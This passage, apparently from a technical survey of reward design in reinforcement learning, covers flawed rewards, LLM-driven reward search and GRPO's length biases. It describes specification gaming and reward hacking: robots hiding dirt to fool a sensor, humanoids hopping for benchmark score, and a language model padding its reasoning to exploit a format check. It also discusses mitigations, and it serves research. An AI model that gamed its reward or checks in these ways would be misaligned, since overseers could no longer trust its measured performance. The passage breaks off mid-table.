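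Once the total for a step has reached zero, further penalties on that step have no effect, so a robot that is already stumbling can hit the terrain harder without losing more reward. Clipping can even favour concentrated harm. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and has to take penalties of 2 in total. Spreading them evenly over two steps leaves it with 0 on each, while taking them all on one step leaves it with 0 on that step and 1 on the other. Without clipping, the total would be 0 either way.

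A log of the clipped total reward shows zero for both a stumble and a crash. Logging every term before clipping adds almost no overhead and lets the designer see which penalty has stopped affecting the reward.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues tested how well people tune rewards on a task small enough that they could check every answer. They reused Singh and colleagues' grid with food and water, in which a thirsty agent can't eat and the reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The task score is again the number of steps without hunger, here out of 200.

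The 30 participants came from four US universities. Seventeen were doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one a postdoctoral researcher. Taking a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify, so the term "expert" overstates the experience of some of them. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents before submitting a final choice. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

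A submitted reward was valid if its best policy did as well on the task as the best policy for the plain score, wherever the food and water were. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed with them in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants submitted a reward that encouraged the wrong behaviour in at least some versions of the task.

The usual mistake was to reward the agent for standing at the water. In the smaller of the two grids used, food and water can be nine moves apart. A successful trip then takes nine steps of walking while hungry, about ten steps of eating before thirst returns, and nine steps back while hungry and thirsty. The average rewards per step, ignoring discounting, are:

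| Reward for hungry and thirsty / only hungry / only thirsty / neither | Drinking forever | A successful trip for food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain task score: 0 / 0 / 1 / 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| One participant: −1 / 0.3 / −0.35 / 1 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Another participant: −0.05 / 0.5 / 0.5 / 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Drinking forever is also better under the last reward, even though it looks like a tie, because the agent reaches the food without getting thirsty on only 39% of its trips (0.9⁹).

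Both participants had ranked the four states sensibly from worst to best. The first said that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and so deserved the maximum reward. In the interviews, 83% of participants reasoned like this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Ranking the states is not enough, because an agent that maximises a sum of rewards also accounts for how many steps it must spend in a bad state to reach a good one. Ranking would be the right method if the agent chose a state once and stayed there.

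Almost all participants (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score. When Booth and colleagues later compared 107 of the participants' rewards, the plain score was the best for two of the four algorithms.

### Rewards that fit only one learner

A valid reward may work only with the algorithm its designer used. To test this, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between the rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, and 0.11 between those for two learning rates. At a τ of 0.07, two randomly chosen rewards keep their order only about 53% of the time.

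Some of this disorder probably doesn't matter, because each ranking rests on ten agents per reward and the order among rewards that all do badly may be mostly chance. But the extreme cases held up in 1,000 further runs. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it were free of hunger for roughly 94,000 of 400,000 steps at γ = 0.8, but for only roughly 13,000 at γ = 0.99. This is probably because, under a constant −1, the value estimates must fall towards −100 at γ = 0.99 but only towards −5 at γ = 0.8, and untried actions look better than they are until the estimates settle.

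Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Among the six possible pairs of four algorithms, only PPO and A2C, both policy-gradient methods, had clearly related rankings (τ = 0.25).

The participants' own rewards suggest that people fall into this trap, though the headline figure of 68% overstates how often. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier discarded a reward that gave at least 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes with at least one of three standard algorithms. That threshold is only 4 steps per 200-step episode. With three algorithms and about four rewards per person, some discarded reward would often meet it by luck.

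Individual cases are more convincing. One participant switched from the reward −0.1 / 0.1 / −0.1 / 1, which scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm, to −5 / 15 / 5 / 100, which scored 1,031. The second reward divided by 100 is close to the first, so scale may explain much of the difference.

If a team tunes the reward with its own algorithm and then tests a rival algorithm on the same reward, the rival may do worse because the reward doesn't suit it. Sabatini and colleagues instead tested their version of soft actor-critic on rewards that earlier designers had tuned for PPO, which makes its equal performance more impressive. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as part of the task and once as a setting of the algorithm, just as Jiang and colleagues separate the evaluation γ from the planning γ.

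### Handing the loop to a language model

In 2023 a language model took over the writing. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4, a model from OpenAI that newer ones have long since overtaken, in the following procedure:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward.
2. It writes 16 different reward functions as short programs.
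3. PPO trains a policy on each reward that runs, and a separate task score, such as the success rate, ranks the policies.
4. The system summarises in text how each term of the best reward changed during training, alongside the task score.
5. GPT-4 receives the best reward with this summary and writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each producing 80 rewards over five rounds. As in the work of Singh and colleagues, the agent learns from one function while another expresses what the designer wants.

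Their published example is a reward for a robot hand that turns an object. The first version added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so the hand got more reward by staying away from the object. One revision replaced the distance d with exp(−10d), which is largest when the hand touches the object. Another made the reward for correct rotation steeper. A third added a penalty for spinning faster than a threshold of 0.5, but as printed, the penalty shrinks from 0.2 just above the threshold to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so it does little to discourage fast spinning. A search that selects by task score can keep a faulty term like this as long as it doesn't lower the score.

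The resulting rewards matched or beat those written by the tasks' expert designers on 24 of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot. The search had an advantage because it could pick from up to 400 candidates by their task scores, while each task had only one human reward. But the settings of PPO had been tuned to suit the human rewards, which should have favoured the experts, according to the findings of Booth and colleagues.

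Feedback on individual reward terms seemed important, since the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 saw only the task score. Two rounds of 16 rewards also did better than a single round of 32.

Many successors change one part of this loop. Before training, CARD checks whether a new reward ranks stored successes above stored failures, which saves training runs. REvolve keeps several populations of rewards instead of a single winner. RDA replaces the task score with a vision-language model that judges pictures of the trained policy.

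### Fourteen methods in one framework

Each of these methods came with its own tests, so nobody could say which changes helped. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* put 14 of them into one program with interchangeable parts and compared six under the same conditions on 21 simulated robot tasks. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four.

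One round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm presses a button shows why such a search needs many candidates. The model wrote eight rewards, and all eight passed the checks for coding errors. After a million training steps on each reward, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded. Reading the code or running it once would not have distinguished the good rewards from the bad ones. In a related test, none of about 600 candidates failed a stricter check, which required each reward function to give an expert's run a higher reward than a random run.

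REvolve scored highest on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA on the fourth, which involved humanoid robots. The differences between the other methods were too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers then switched on 30 individual design choices, one at a time, across nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last one;
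- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
- ranking the candidates by task success;
- showing the model the last four turns of its conversation.

With 30 tests, about one choice could appear helpful by chance. More surprisingly, advice on reward engineering, the simulator's source code and feedback on individual terms made no clear difference, although feedback on individual terms had seemed valuable in Eureka. A stronger model may need less help, but the tasks also differed from Eureka's.

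The benefit of repeated revision also shrank. On seven of ten robot-arm tasks, results were about the same whether the model wrote all 16 candidate rewards at once or over several rounds. Revision helped on the other three, which were harder. Most later changes adjusted the weights of existing terms, much as a person would, and the rewards did not get closer to the benchmark's hand-written ones as the search went on.

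Finally, the researchers tuned the search procedure itself. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 combinations of design choices on four tasks and kept the last, which raised the success rate by 0.21. A second version replaced the vision-language model's judgement with the benchmark's reward. These two versions ranked first and second overall, and still did without the tasks used in development. The cause of the gain is less clear, because the final step simultaneously changed the choice of checkpoint, removed early stopping and increased the number of training runs.

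### High scores for the wrong behaviour

The benchmark paper concludes from these results that searching widely with a language model finds better rewards than people write by hand, and that searching over search procedures works better than choosing one by intuition. It compares this to the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human insight.

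The results support this as long as the goal is a high score. To check whether high-scoring policies also did what a person would want, two of the authors rated 257 video clips for whether the robot completed the task and whether it moved naturally. They judged all nine high-scoring HumanoidBench policies unnatural, and across all the clips from that benchmark, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

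There were only two raters, and both knew the project and its purpose, so their ratings are weak evidence of what people in general would accept. They agreed well on completion (rank correlation 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). There were also only two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling.

The strongest evidence doesn't depend on personal taste. In HumanoidBench, hand-written policies that hopped or rocked in place scored about as high as the trained ones, so the benchmark rewards behaviour that nobody would call walking. The care robot's force was measured at more than 3 kilonewtons. A wider search for policies that score well on either benchmark would find such behaviour more reliably.

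Replacing the score with a judge that watches the robot helps only with what the judge can see. On the care tasks, human raters gave an average completion score of 0.45, while the benchmark, which measures contact and force, gave 0.24. The raters often couldn't tell from the video whether the tool was touching the patient. On poor policies, the vision-language model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark as the human ratings. On the best policies, the model's average error nearly doubled, to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human error stayed near 0.23. A search that relies on such a model therefore gets less accurate feedback once its policies become good.

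People also noticed that some camera angles hid the outcome and that some task descriptions were wrong. A search would have kept optimising without correcting these faults. This suggests that the search should set the weights and people should decide what the score measures, including how the robot ought to move. Ma and colleagues tried a version of this in 2023 by replacing the automatic summary with a person's description of what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running. The resulting robot was slightly slower than the one trained for the best score, but a large majority of 20 outside viewers preferred it.

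## Checking a reward and repairing it

A designer can find many faults in a reward before training by writing out a few runs of the task by hand and adding up the reward each would receive. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks, several of this kind, and applied them to 19 published papers on self-driving cars. They studied ten closely, mostly with help from the people who wrote them.

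### Ranking runs by hand

The simplest check is whether the returns put the runs in the order a person would. Knox and colleagues compared a car that arrives safely, a car that drives well but crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked until time runs out. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car to a certain crash. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. Five of the nine are shown here, without discounting:

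| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City streets | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

(For the crowd, the paper prints a crash return of −515.71, but its formula gives about −2,342, which is also the value that fits its later results.)

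The city reward gives 1 per metre of progress, so the car earns 500 before it crashes. The penalty for wrecking the car completely is 0.00002, which the car earns back in 0.02 millimetres of progress, while the penalty for leaving the lane is 2. The roundabout reward's crash penalty of 10 looks more sensible, but driving at the best speed earns about 49 per second, so the penalty cancels only a fifth of a second of driving.

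How well the check works depends on which runs are chosen. Suppose the reward is the share of the route completed. A car that always stops halfway gets 0.5 per trip, and a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off gets the same on average. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service for their own commutes, so this reward leaves out something that matters to passengers.

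### Looking for loops

The designer can next look for a route that returns to its starting point with a positive total reward, like the corridor agent's pacing. In a small simulated task, a standard shortest-path algorithm can search for such loops exhaustively. In a large task, the designer can pair each rewarded action with the action that undoes it, such as approaching and retreating, and add the two rewards.

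One highway reward gives 0.5 for overtaking a car and subtracts 0.25 for changing lanes. An agent that repeatedly dropped back to overtake the same car would collect the 0.5 each time but still lose reward overall, because slowing from 80 to 60 kilometres an hour reduces the reward by 0.5 on every step.

Loops usually come from shaping rewards, which at least 13 of the 19 driving papers used. Knox and colleagues studied eight of those 13 closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy. Shaping can also do harm without creating a loop, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

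### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank a certain crash below staying parked and still favour very dangerous driving. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

G(parked) = p G(arrive) + (1 − p) G(crash).

The intersection reward is the easiest to work through. It charges 0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and pays 1 for reaching the far side. Knox and colleagues assume that the turn covers 20 metres and takes 4 seconds, and that a parked car runs out of time after 20 seconds:

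- Arriving takes 20 steps and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- Crashing halfway takes 10 steps and returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- Staying parked takes 100 steps and returns −1.

This gives p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835. Under this reward, driving scores higher than staying parked even if 16% of trips end in a crash. At the break-even point, the car makes about 5.1 successful trips per crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash, which comes to 0.11 kilometres per collision. Discounting at the γ of 0.99 used in training raises this only to about 0.14 kilometres.

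The crowd-driving reward was the strictest of the nine, but it still favours driving over staying parked unless the car crashes more than about once per kilometre. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US crash about 2,000 times less often than that. For the intersection reward to require their crash rate, it would have to favour driving only when the car completes more than about 100,000 successful trips per crash. Each successful trip is worth 1.8 more than staying parked, so the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

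An agent that is still learning might respond to such a penalty by never moving. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest either starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the agent improves. In the second option, the low early penalty is temporary shaping, so the final task still has the right level of risk.

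### Scripting a cheap exploit

A designer who suspects a loophole can write a short program that exploits it and see how well the program scores. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) does this for a robot in a grid of 25 cells, with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry the patches to the bin one at a time or hide them under a rug. A cheap sensor supplies the reward by counting the cells that don't look dirty.

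Over 20 random layouts, a script that hid the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor, the maximum, and put nothing in the bin. A script that put dirt in the bin scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 patches on average. The sensor reward therefore gave the robot no incentive to deliver dirt. A neural network trained on that reward in one layout learned to hide two patches and deliver none.

The scripted walkers that got high scores on HumanoidBench by hopping exposed the same kind of fault. A script can show that a loophole exists, but a failed script is weak evidence that none exists, because training may find an exploit the designer didn't think of.

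### Scoring agreement with a person

With more than a few runs, it helps to summarise the comparisons in one number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a version of the Kendall's τ used in the previous section. A person compares pairs of runs, or of gambles between runs, and a program compares the same pairs by their expected return. The coefficient is

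(P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) ),

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X the number of ties under the reward alone, and Y the number of ties for the person alone. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing is worth 4 on average, so it ranks above staying parked. A person would probably prefer staying parked to the gamble but agree with the reward on the other five pairs of these four options. The coefficient is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

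The one disagreement is on the most important pair, even though the score looks decent. Under this reward, driving is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. The designer should therefore check which pairs the disagreements fall on as well as the total score.

The coefficient doesn't change if the designer multiplies the reward by a positive number or adds a potential-based term, as long as both runs in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. The potential changes a complete run's return by −Φ(s₀), which cancels only if the starts match. With short clips cut from the middle of a run, the added term can also change the coefficient, because the potential of the last state doesn't cancel.

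Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on the task with food and water, where many experts had submitted faulty rewards. Participants chose between two rewards at a time, using a ranking of 12 runs as a guide. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the two rankings. Their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. The ranking came from the task's own score, so it had none of the mistakes a human expert might make, and the researchers didn't count the time needed to produce a ranking.

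In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then ran a harder test, asking another 11 practitioners to tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, from scratch. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. All participants could see the return of each run in a pair, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five people's rewards.

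The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The 20% has a standard error of 20 points, which is what one perfect reward and four useless ones would produce. People adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so it didn't save much work. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robots, these models did as well as or better than models trained with the usual loss.

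### Distances between reward functions

A designer who already trusts one reward function may want to know how far another departs from it. Comparing the two number by number would be misleading, because adding a potential-based term can change every reward value without changing the best policy. EPIC, a distance introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), removes such terms before comparing the functions.

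*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes out the formula. Each reward r(s, a, s′) becomes

C(r) = r(s, a, s′) + E[ γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′) ],

where S and S′ are states drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and A is a random action. To see why potentials disappear, put γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in place of r and write m for the average potential. The four terms are

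- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),
- γ²m − γΦ(s′),
- −γm + Φ(s),
- −γ²m + γm,

and they add up to zero. Two rewards that differ only by a potential therefore have the same C.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). Scale and constant shifts don't affect the correlation, so they don't affect the distance either. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.5 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1 for exact opposites. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that the distance gives an upper bound on how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the other reward. In its experiments, the distance also predicted how well agents trained on learned rewards would do, even in new environments.

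EPIC draws the two states of a transition independently, so it also compares rewards on moves that can't happen, such as a jump across a maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may give meaningless numbers for such moves. *STARC* (2023) compares many variants of such distances, which differ in how they remove potentials and how they measure what remains.

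All these distances require a trusted reward to compare against. A designer who has a task reward can use them to check a shaped or learned version of it, but not to check whether the task reward itself is right. The distances also don't measure how fast an agent learns, and faster learning is usually the reason for adding a potential.

### What to record during training

Once training starts, the most useful thing to record is a measure of success that the agent isn't trained on, such as deliveries to the bin or finished races. In the cleaning task, this measure stayed near zero for all 500 training episodes. If the designer uses this measure to choose between rewards or saved policies, the selection process optimises it too, so the designer should keep a second measure for the final test.

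Plotting each reward term separately and watching a few videos usually narrows down the cause. The common failures leave different traces:

| Failure | Proxy reward | True measure | Other signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting a bonus in a loop | Keeps rising | Near zero | Episodes last until the time limit |
| Ending the episode to escape penalties | Rises, then levels off below zero | Near zero | Episodes become very short |
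| Standing still to avoid penalties | Near zero | Near zero | Penalty terms shrink, along with movement |
| Stopping at a subgoal | Levels off | Near zero | One term is at its maximum and the next at zero |
| Exploiting a bug or a sensor | Often jumps suddenly | Flat or falling | One term accounts for the jump |
| Optimising a flawed proxy too far | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls | Videos change in character at the turning point |
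| Failing to learn | Low | Low | No term improves much |

Some faults in a reward appear only late in training, so an early test can miss them. In *R²PO* (2026), a language model had to mark its reasoning and its answer with tags. The training reward checked only that the tags were present, while the test allowed each tag just once. The model eventually began adding redundant blocks of reasoning, and its test rewards varied more between steps 2,500 and 3,000 than they had at the start of training.

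Testing a reward in new settings reveals faults that longer training doesn't. For example, many of the experts' rewards for the food and water task failed only when the food and water were in opposite corners.

Agents can behave badly because they haven't learned enough, even when the reward is right. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a grid in which agents learned to enter a pit after its reward was changed to +5. Entering the pit is the best policy only when its reward is above 7.774, so at +5 the agents had not learned enough. At +20 the best policy was to head for the nearest pit, and agents learned that policy in all ten runs. The two cases look identical on video, and the researchers first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking.

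Computing the best policy would show whether the reward or the learner is causing the bad behaviour, but this is impossible in most large tasks. A practical substitute is to edit the bad behaviour out of a recorded run and compare the returns of the two versions. If the edited run earns less, the reward encourages the bad behaviour. If it earns more, the problem is more likely to be in the learner, although some other bad behaviour might earn more still.

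### Treating the written reward as evidence

When a designer finds a fault in the reward, correcting it is usually the best repair. Other methods try to limit the damage from faults that nobody has found. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is an influential early example, in which the agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Because the designer has tested the reward only in certain training environments, it shows which behaviour is good there but may be a poor guide elsewhere.

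Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as steps on grass. If the true weights are w, the method assumes that the probability of the designer writing a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β w·φ),

where φ contains the average feature totals of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights.

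In their example, the designer expects only dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. The training maps contain no lava, so every weight for lava explains the written reward equally well. Suppose the agent considers the weights −1, 0 and +1. Their average is 0, so an agent that maximised its expected reward would drive straight through the lava. Under this method, the agent instead plans for the worst weight at each step, so each lava cell gives a reward of −1 and a short detour is worthwhile.

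In test maps with 5% lava, this agent entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It did so even when it had only 50 raw measurements per cell and no lava detector. Both agents did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The same caution would make the agent avoid an unexpected pot of gold, just as it avoids lava. The method also requires the true reward to be close to a weighted sum of the chosen features, and its inference involves solving a planning problem, which is slow in anything larger than a small grid.

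He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same kind of uncertainty to choose tests instead of making the agent cautious. Their system proposes the environment where the designer's response would give the most information about the true reward. The designer revises the reward to work there, and the process repeats. In a simplified driving task, this method improved the car's behaviour in unseen environments more quickly. The method takes more of the designer's time and can only propose situations that the simulator can represent.

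### Penalties and hard constraints

If the designer knows how an agent might cheat, a constraint can forbid it. In the cleaning task, Osei counts a cost of 1 whenever the robot hides a patch of dirt, and 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Each patch the robot deals with raises the sensor score by 1, and the robot either delivers it or incurs a cost, so over any episode

gain in sensor score = deliveries + cost.

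A hard limit of K on the cost would therefore guarantee that deliveries are at least the gain in sensor score minus K. But a robot that does nothing also meets this guarantee, since its deliveries and its gain in sensor score are both zero. Osei derived the guarantee but did not train an agent under a hard limit.

The experiment instead subtracted 2 from the agent's reward for each unit of cost. This agent hid nothing and delivered two of the four patches in a single layout, while the agent without the penalty delivered none. The penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because every training batch also included demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the penalised agent's performance fell back towards that of the unpenalised one.

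Osei also reports that the final policy never abandoned dirt, but the published cost of 1 with no hiding means the robot ended the episode still carrying a patch. Discounting may explain this, because picking up a patch earns 1 immediately, while the penalty of 2 comes only at the end. At the γ of 0.95 used in training, and ignoring the shaping reward, picking up a patch the robot can't deliver still raises the discounted return if more than 13 steps remain.

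Constraints work best when the harms are few and known. *Correlated Proxies* notes that they replace the problem of designing a reward with the problem of choosing the right constraints. An exploit that no constraint covers would still earn as much reward as before.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer who can't list the possible exploits may still have a policy that behaves acceptably. *Correlated Proxies* adds a penalty that keeps the states the agent visits, and the actions it takes there, close to that policy's. It calculates the penalty by training a second network to tell which of the two policies a state and action came from.

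The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and blood-sugar figures are in thousands.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
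| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the blood-sugar task here, the proxy rewards saving money on insulin, and the true reward is the patient's health. Pan and colleagues assigned these roles the other way round.

In every task, training on the proxy alone did far worse than the trusted policy, while training with the penalty on visits did better than the trusted policy. The blood-sugar task shows why penalising only unusual actions isn't enough. Giving slightly less insulin at each step looks almost the same as the trusted policy, but over time it pushes the patient's blood sugar well outside the healthy range.

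The drawback is that the agent can't move far from the trusted policy even when a very different one would be better. In the pandemic task, the penalty on visits closed only about 11% of the gap between the trusted policy and training on the true reward, compared with 84% in the traffic task. These results also use the penalty strength that worked best for each method, judged by the true reward. Outside an experiment, the designer doesn't have that reward and would have to choose the strength some other way.

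### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

The worst-case reward that Liu and colleagues train against can be unrealistically harsh, which makes the agent too cautious. They therefore offer a second version that considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and commuting time.

With the second version, the designer can also see which weights would hurt the current policy most, and so which part of the proxy to examine first. This version did best when the worst-case reward used only the features from its training. When the worst-case reward could also use features missing from training, the second version's advantage shrank, while the more general version lost very little.

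Part of the improvement over the older method arises because that method's network for comparing visits was trained too little, so it did not detect some states that the trusted policy never reached. Training the network for longer made the older method more robust without changing its objective, but required more computation.

The designer also has to choose r, the assumed correlation between the proxy and the true reward, without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The value they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar. But r determines which rewards count as plausible, so a high worst-case return may only mean that the designer has ruled out the true reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when r is unknown, it is unclear which worst case matters.

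## Rewards and discounting in training language models

Language models first learn to predict text. Reinforcement learning then trains them further on tasks such as maths problems, programming and operating software. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the usual terms apply. The policy is the language model. An action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the prompt plus every token so far. The episode lasts until the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit. Typically every reward is zero until the end, when a program checks the answer and gives 1 or 0. Nearly all training code sets γ = 1.

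A step doesn't have to be a token. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, compare three choices:

| One step is | Length of an episode | What γ below 1 would penalise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A token | Often thousands of steps | Every extra token |
| A whole response | One step for a single question, one per turn for an agent that uses tools | Every extra turn |
| A whole interaction | Always one step | Nothing |

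The effect of a discount factor depends on what counts as a step, as it does for robots that act at different speeds. At γ = 0.99, the half-life of 69 steps is a few sentences if a step is a token, but longer than most agents' entire task if a step is a turn. With γ = 0.99 per token, a reward of 1 for a correct answer after 1,000 tokens would be discounted to about 0.00004.

### How GRPO turns a reward into an update

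Most current methods build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO usually trains a second network, about as large as the language model, to estimate the value of each partial response. GRPO saves this cost by comparing several responses to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of responses, 64 in the original work.
2. A checking program or a learned reward model scores each one.
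3. The algorithm computes each response's advantage, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes every token of a response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in a correct response gets this advantage of 1.73, even tokens in a mistaken step that the model later corrected.

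GRPO also limits how far each update can go. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The objective for that token is

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which many later versions leave out. At ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with positive advantage by more than 20% brings no further gain.

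If all eight responses are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The division also removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose all eight responses are wrong but four earn a bonus of 0.01 for correct formatting. The advantages are then +1 and −1, the same as if the bonus had been 1. So even a small secondary reward can dominate the update when the main reward is the same for the whole group.

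### How normalisation can lengthen responses by accident

The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over the group. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this favours long wrong answers. If two wrong responses have the same advantage but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 4,000, each token in the longer one receives a quarter of the penalty. Among correct responses, shorter ones get more reinforcement per token. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in several popular implementations of PPO, some of which predate GRPO. This bias may explain part of the growth in response length that people had often taken as a sign of better reasoning.

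Dividing by the standard deviation causes another bias by raising the relative weight of questions whose responses are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. In a group with seven correct responses and one wrong one, the absolute advantages add up to 5.3, compared with 8 in an evenly split group of the same size. Without the division, the totals would be 1.75 and 4, so the division raises the lopsided question's weight from 44% to 66% of the even question's. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that the formula gives the most weight to questions that are almost decided, but this is true only of the odd response out, which has an advantage of −2.65, while each response in the even group has an advantage of +1 or −1.

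*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested the effect on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. With the division, response length grew faster and stayed higher, while the training reward stalled. The researchers then trained one model on only the positive advantages and another on only the negative ones. Only the second showed the same growth, so the early growth came from penalizing wrong answers rather than reinforcing good long ones.

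Liu, Chen and colleagues remove both divisions in a version called Dr. GRPO, which stopped wrong responses from growing steadily longer and did not hurt accuracy. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes another widely used variant, DAPO, which gives every token in the group equal weight.

Normalisation may not be the only cause. *Ring-Zero* (2026) found that the model's responses kept getting longer on simple questions that it already answered correctly at the first attempt. The length bias favours short responses among correct ones, so it doesn't directly explain this growth. Perhaps habits that the model learns on hard questions carry over to easy ones.

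### Discounting as a length penalty

When the only reward comes at the end, a γ below 1 penalizes length, because a correct answer after K tokens is worth about γᴷ. If γ is below about 0.99994, a policy that answers 80% of questions correctly in 1,000 tokens each gets a higher average return than one that answers 95% correctly in 4,000 tokens each.

| γ per token | 80% accurate, 1,000 tokens | 95% accurate, 4,000 tokens |
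| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.99999 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 0.9999 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

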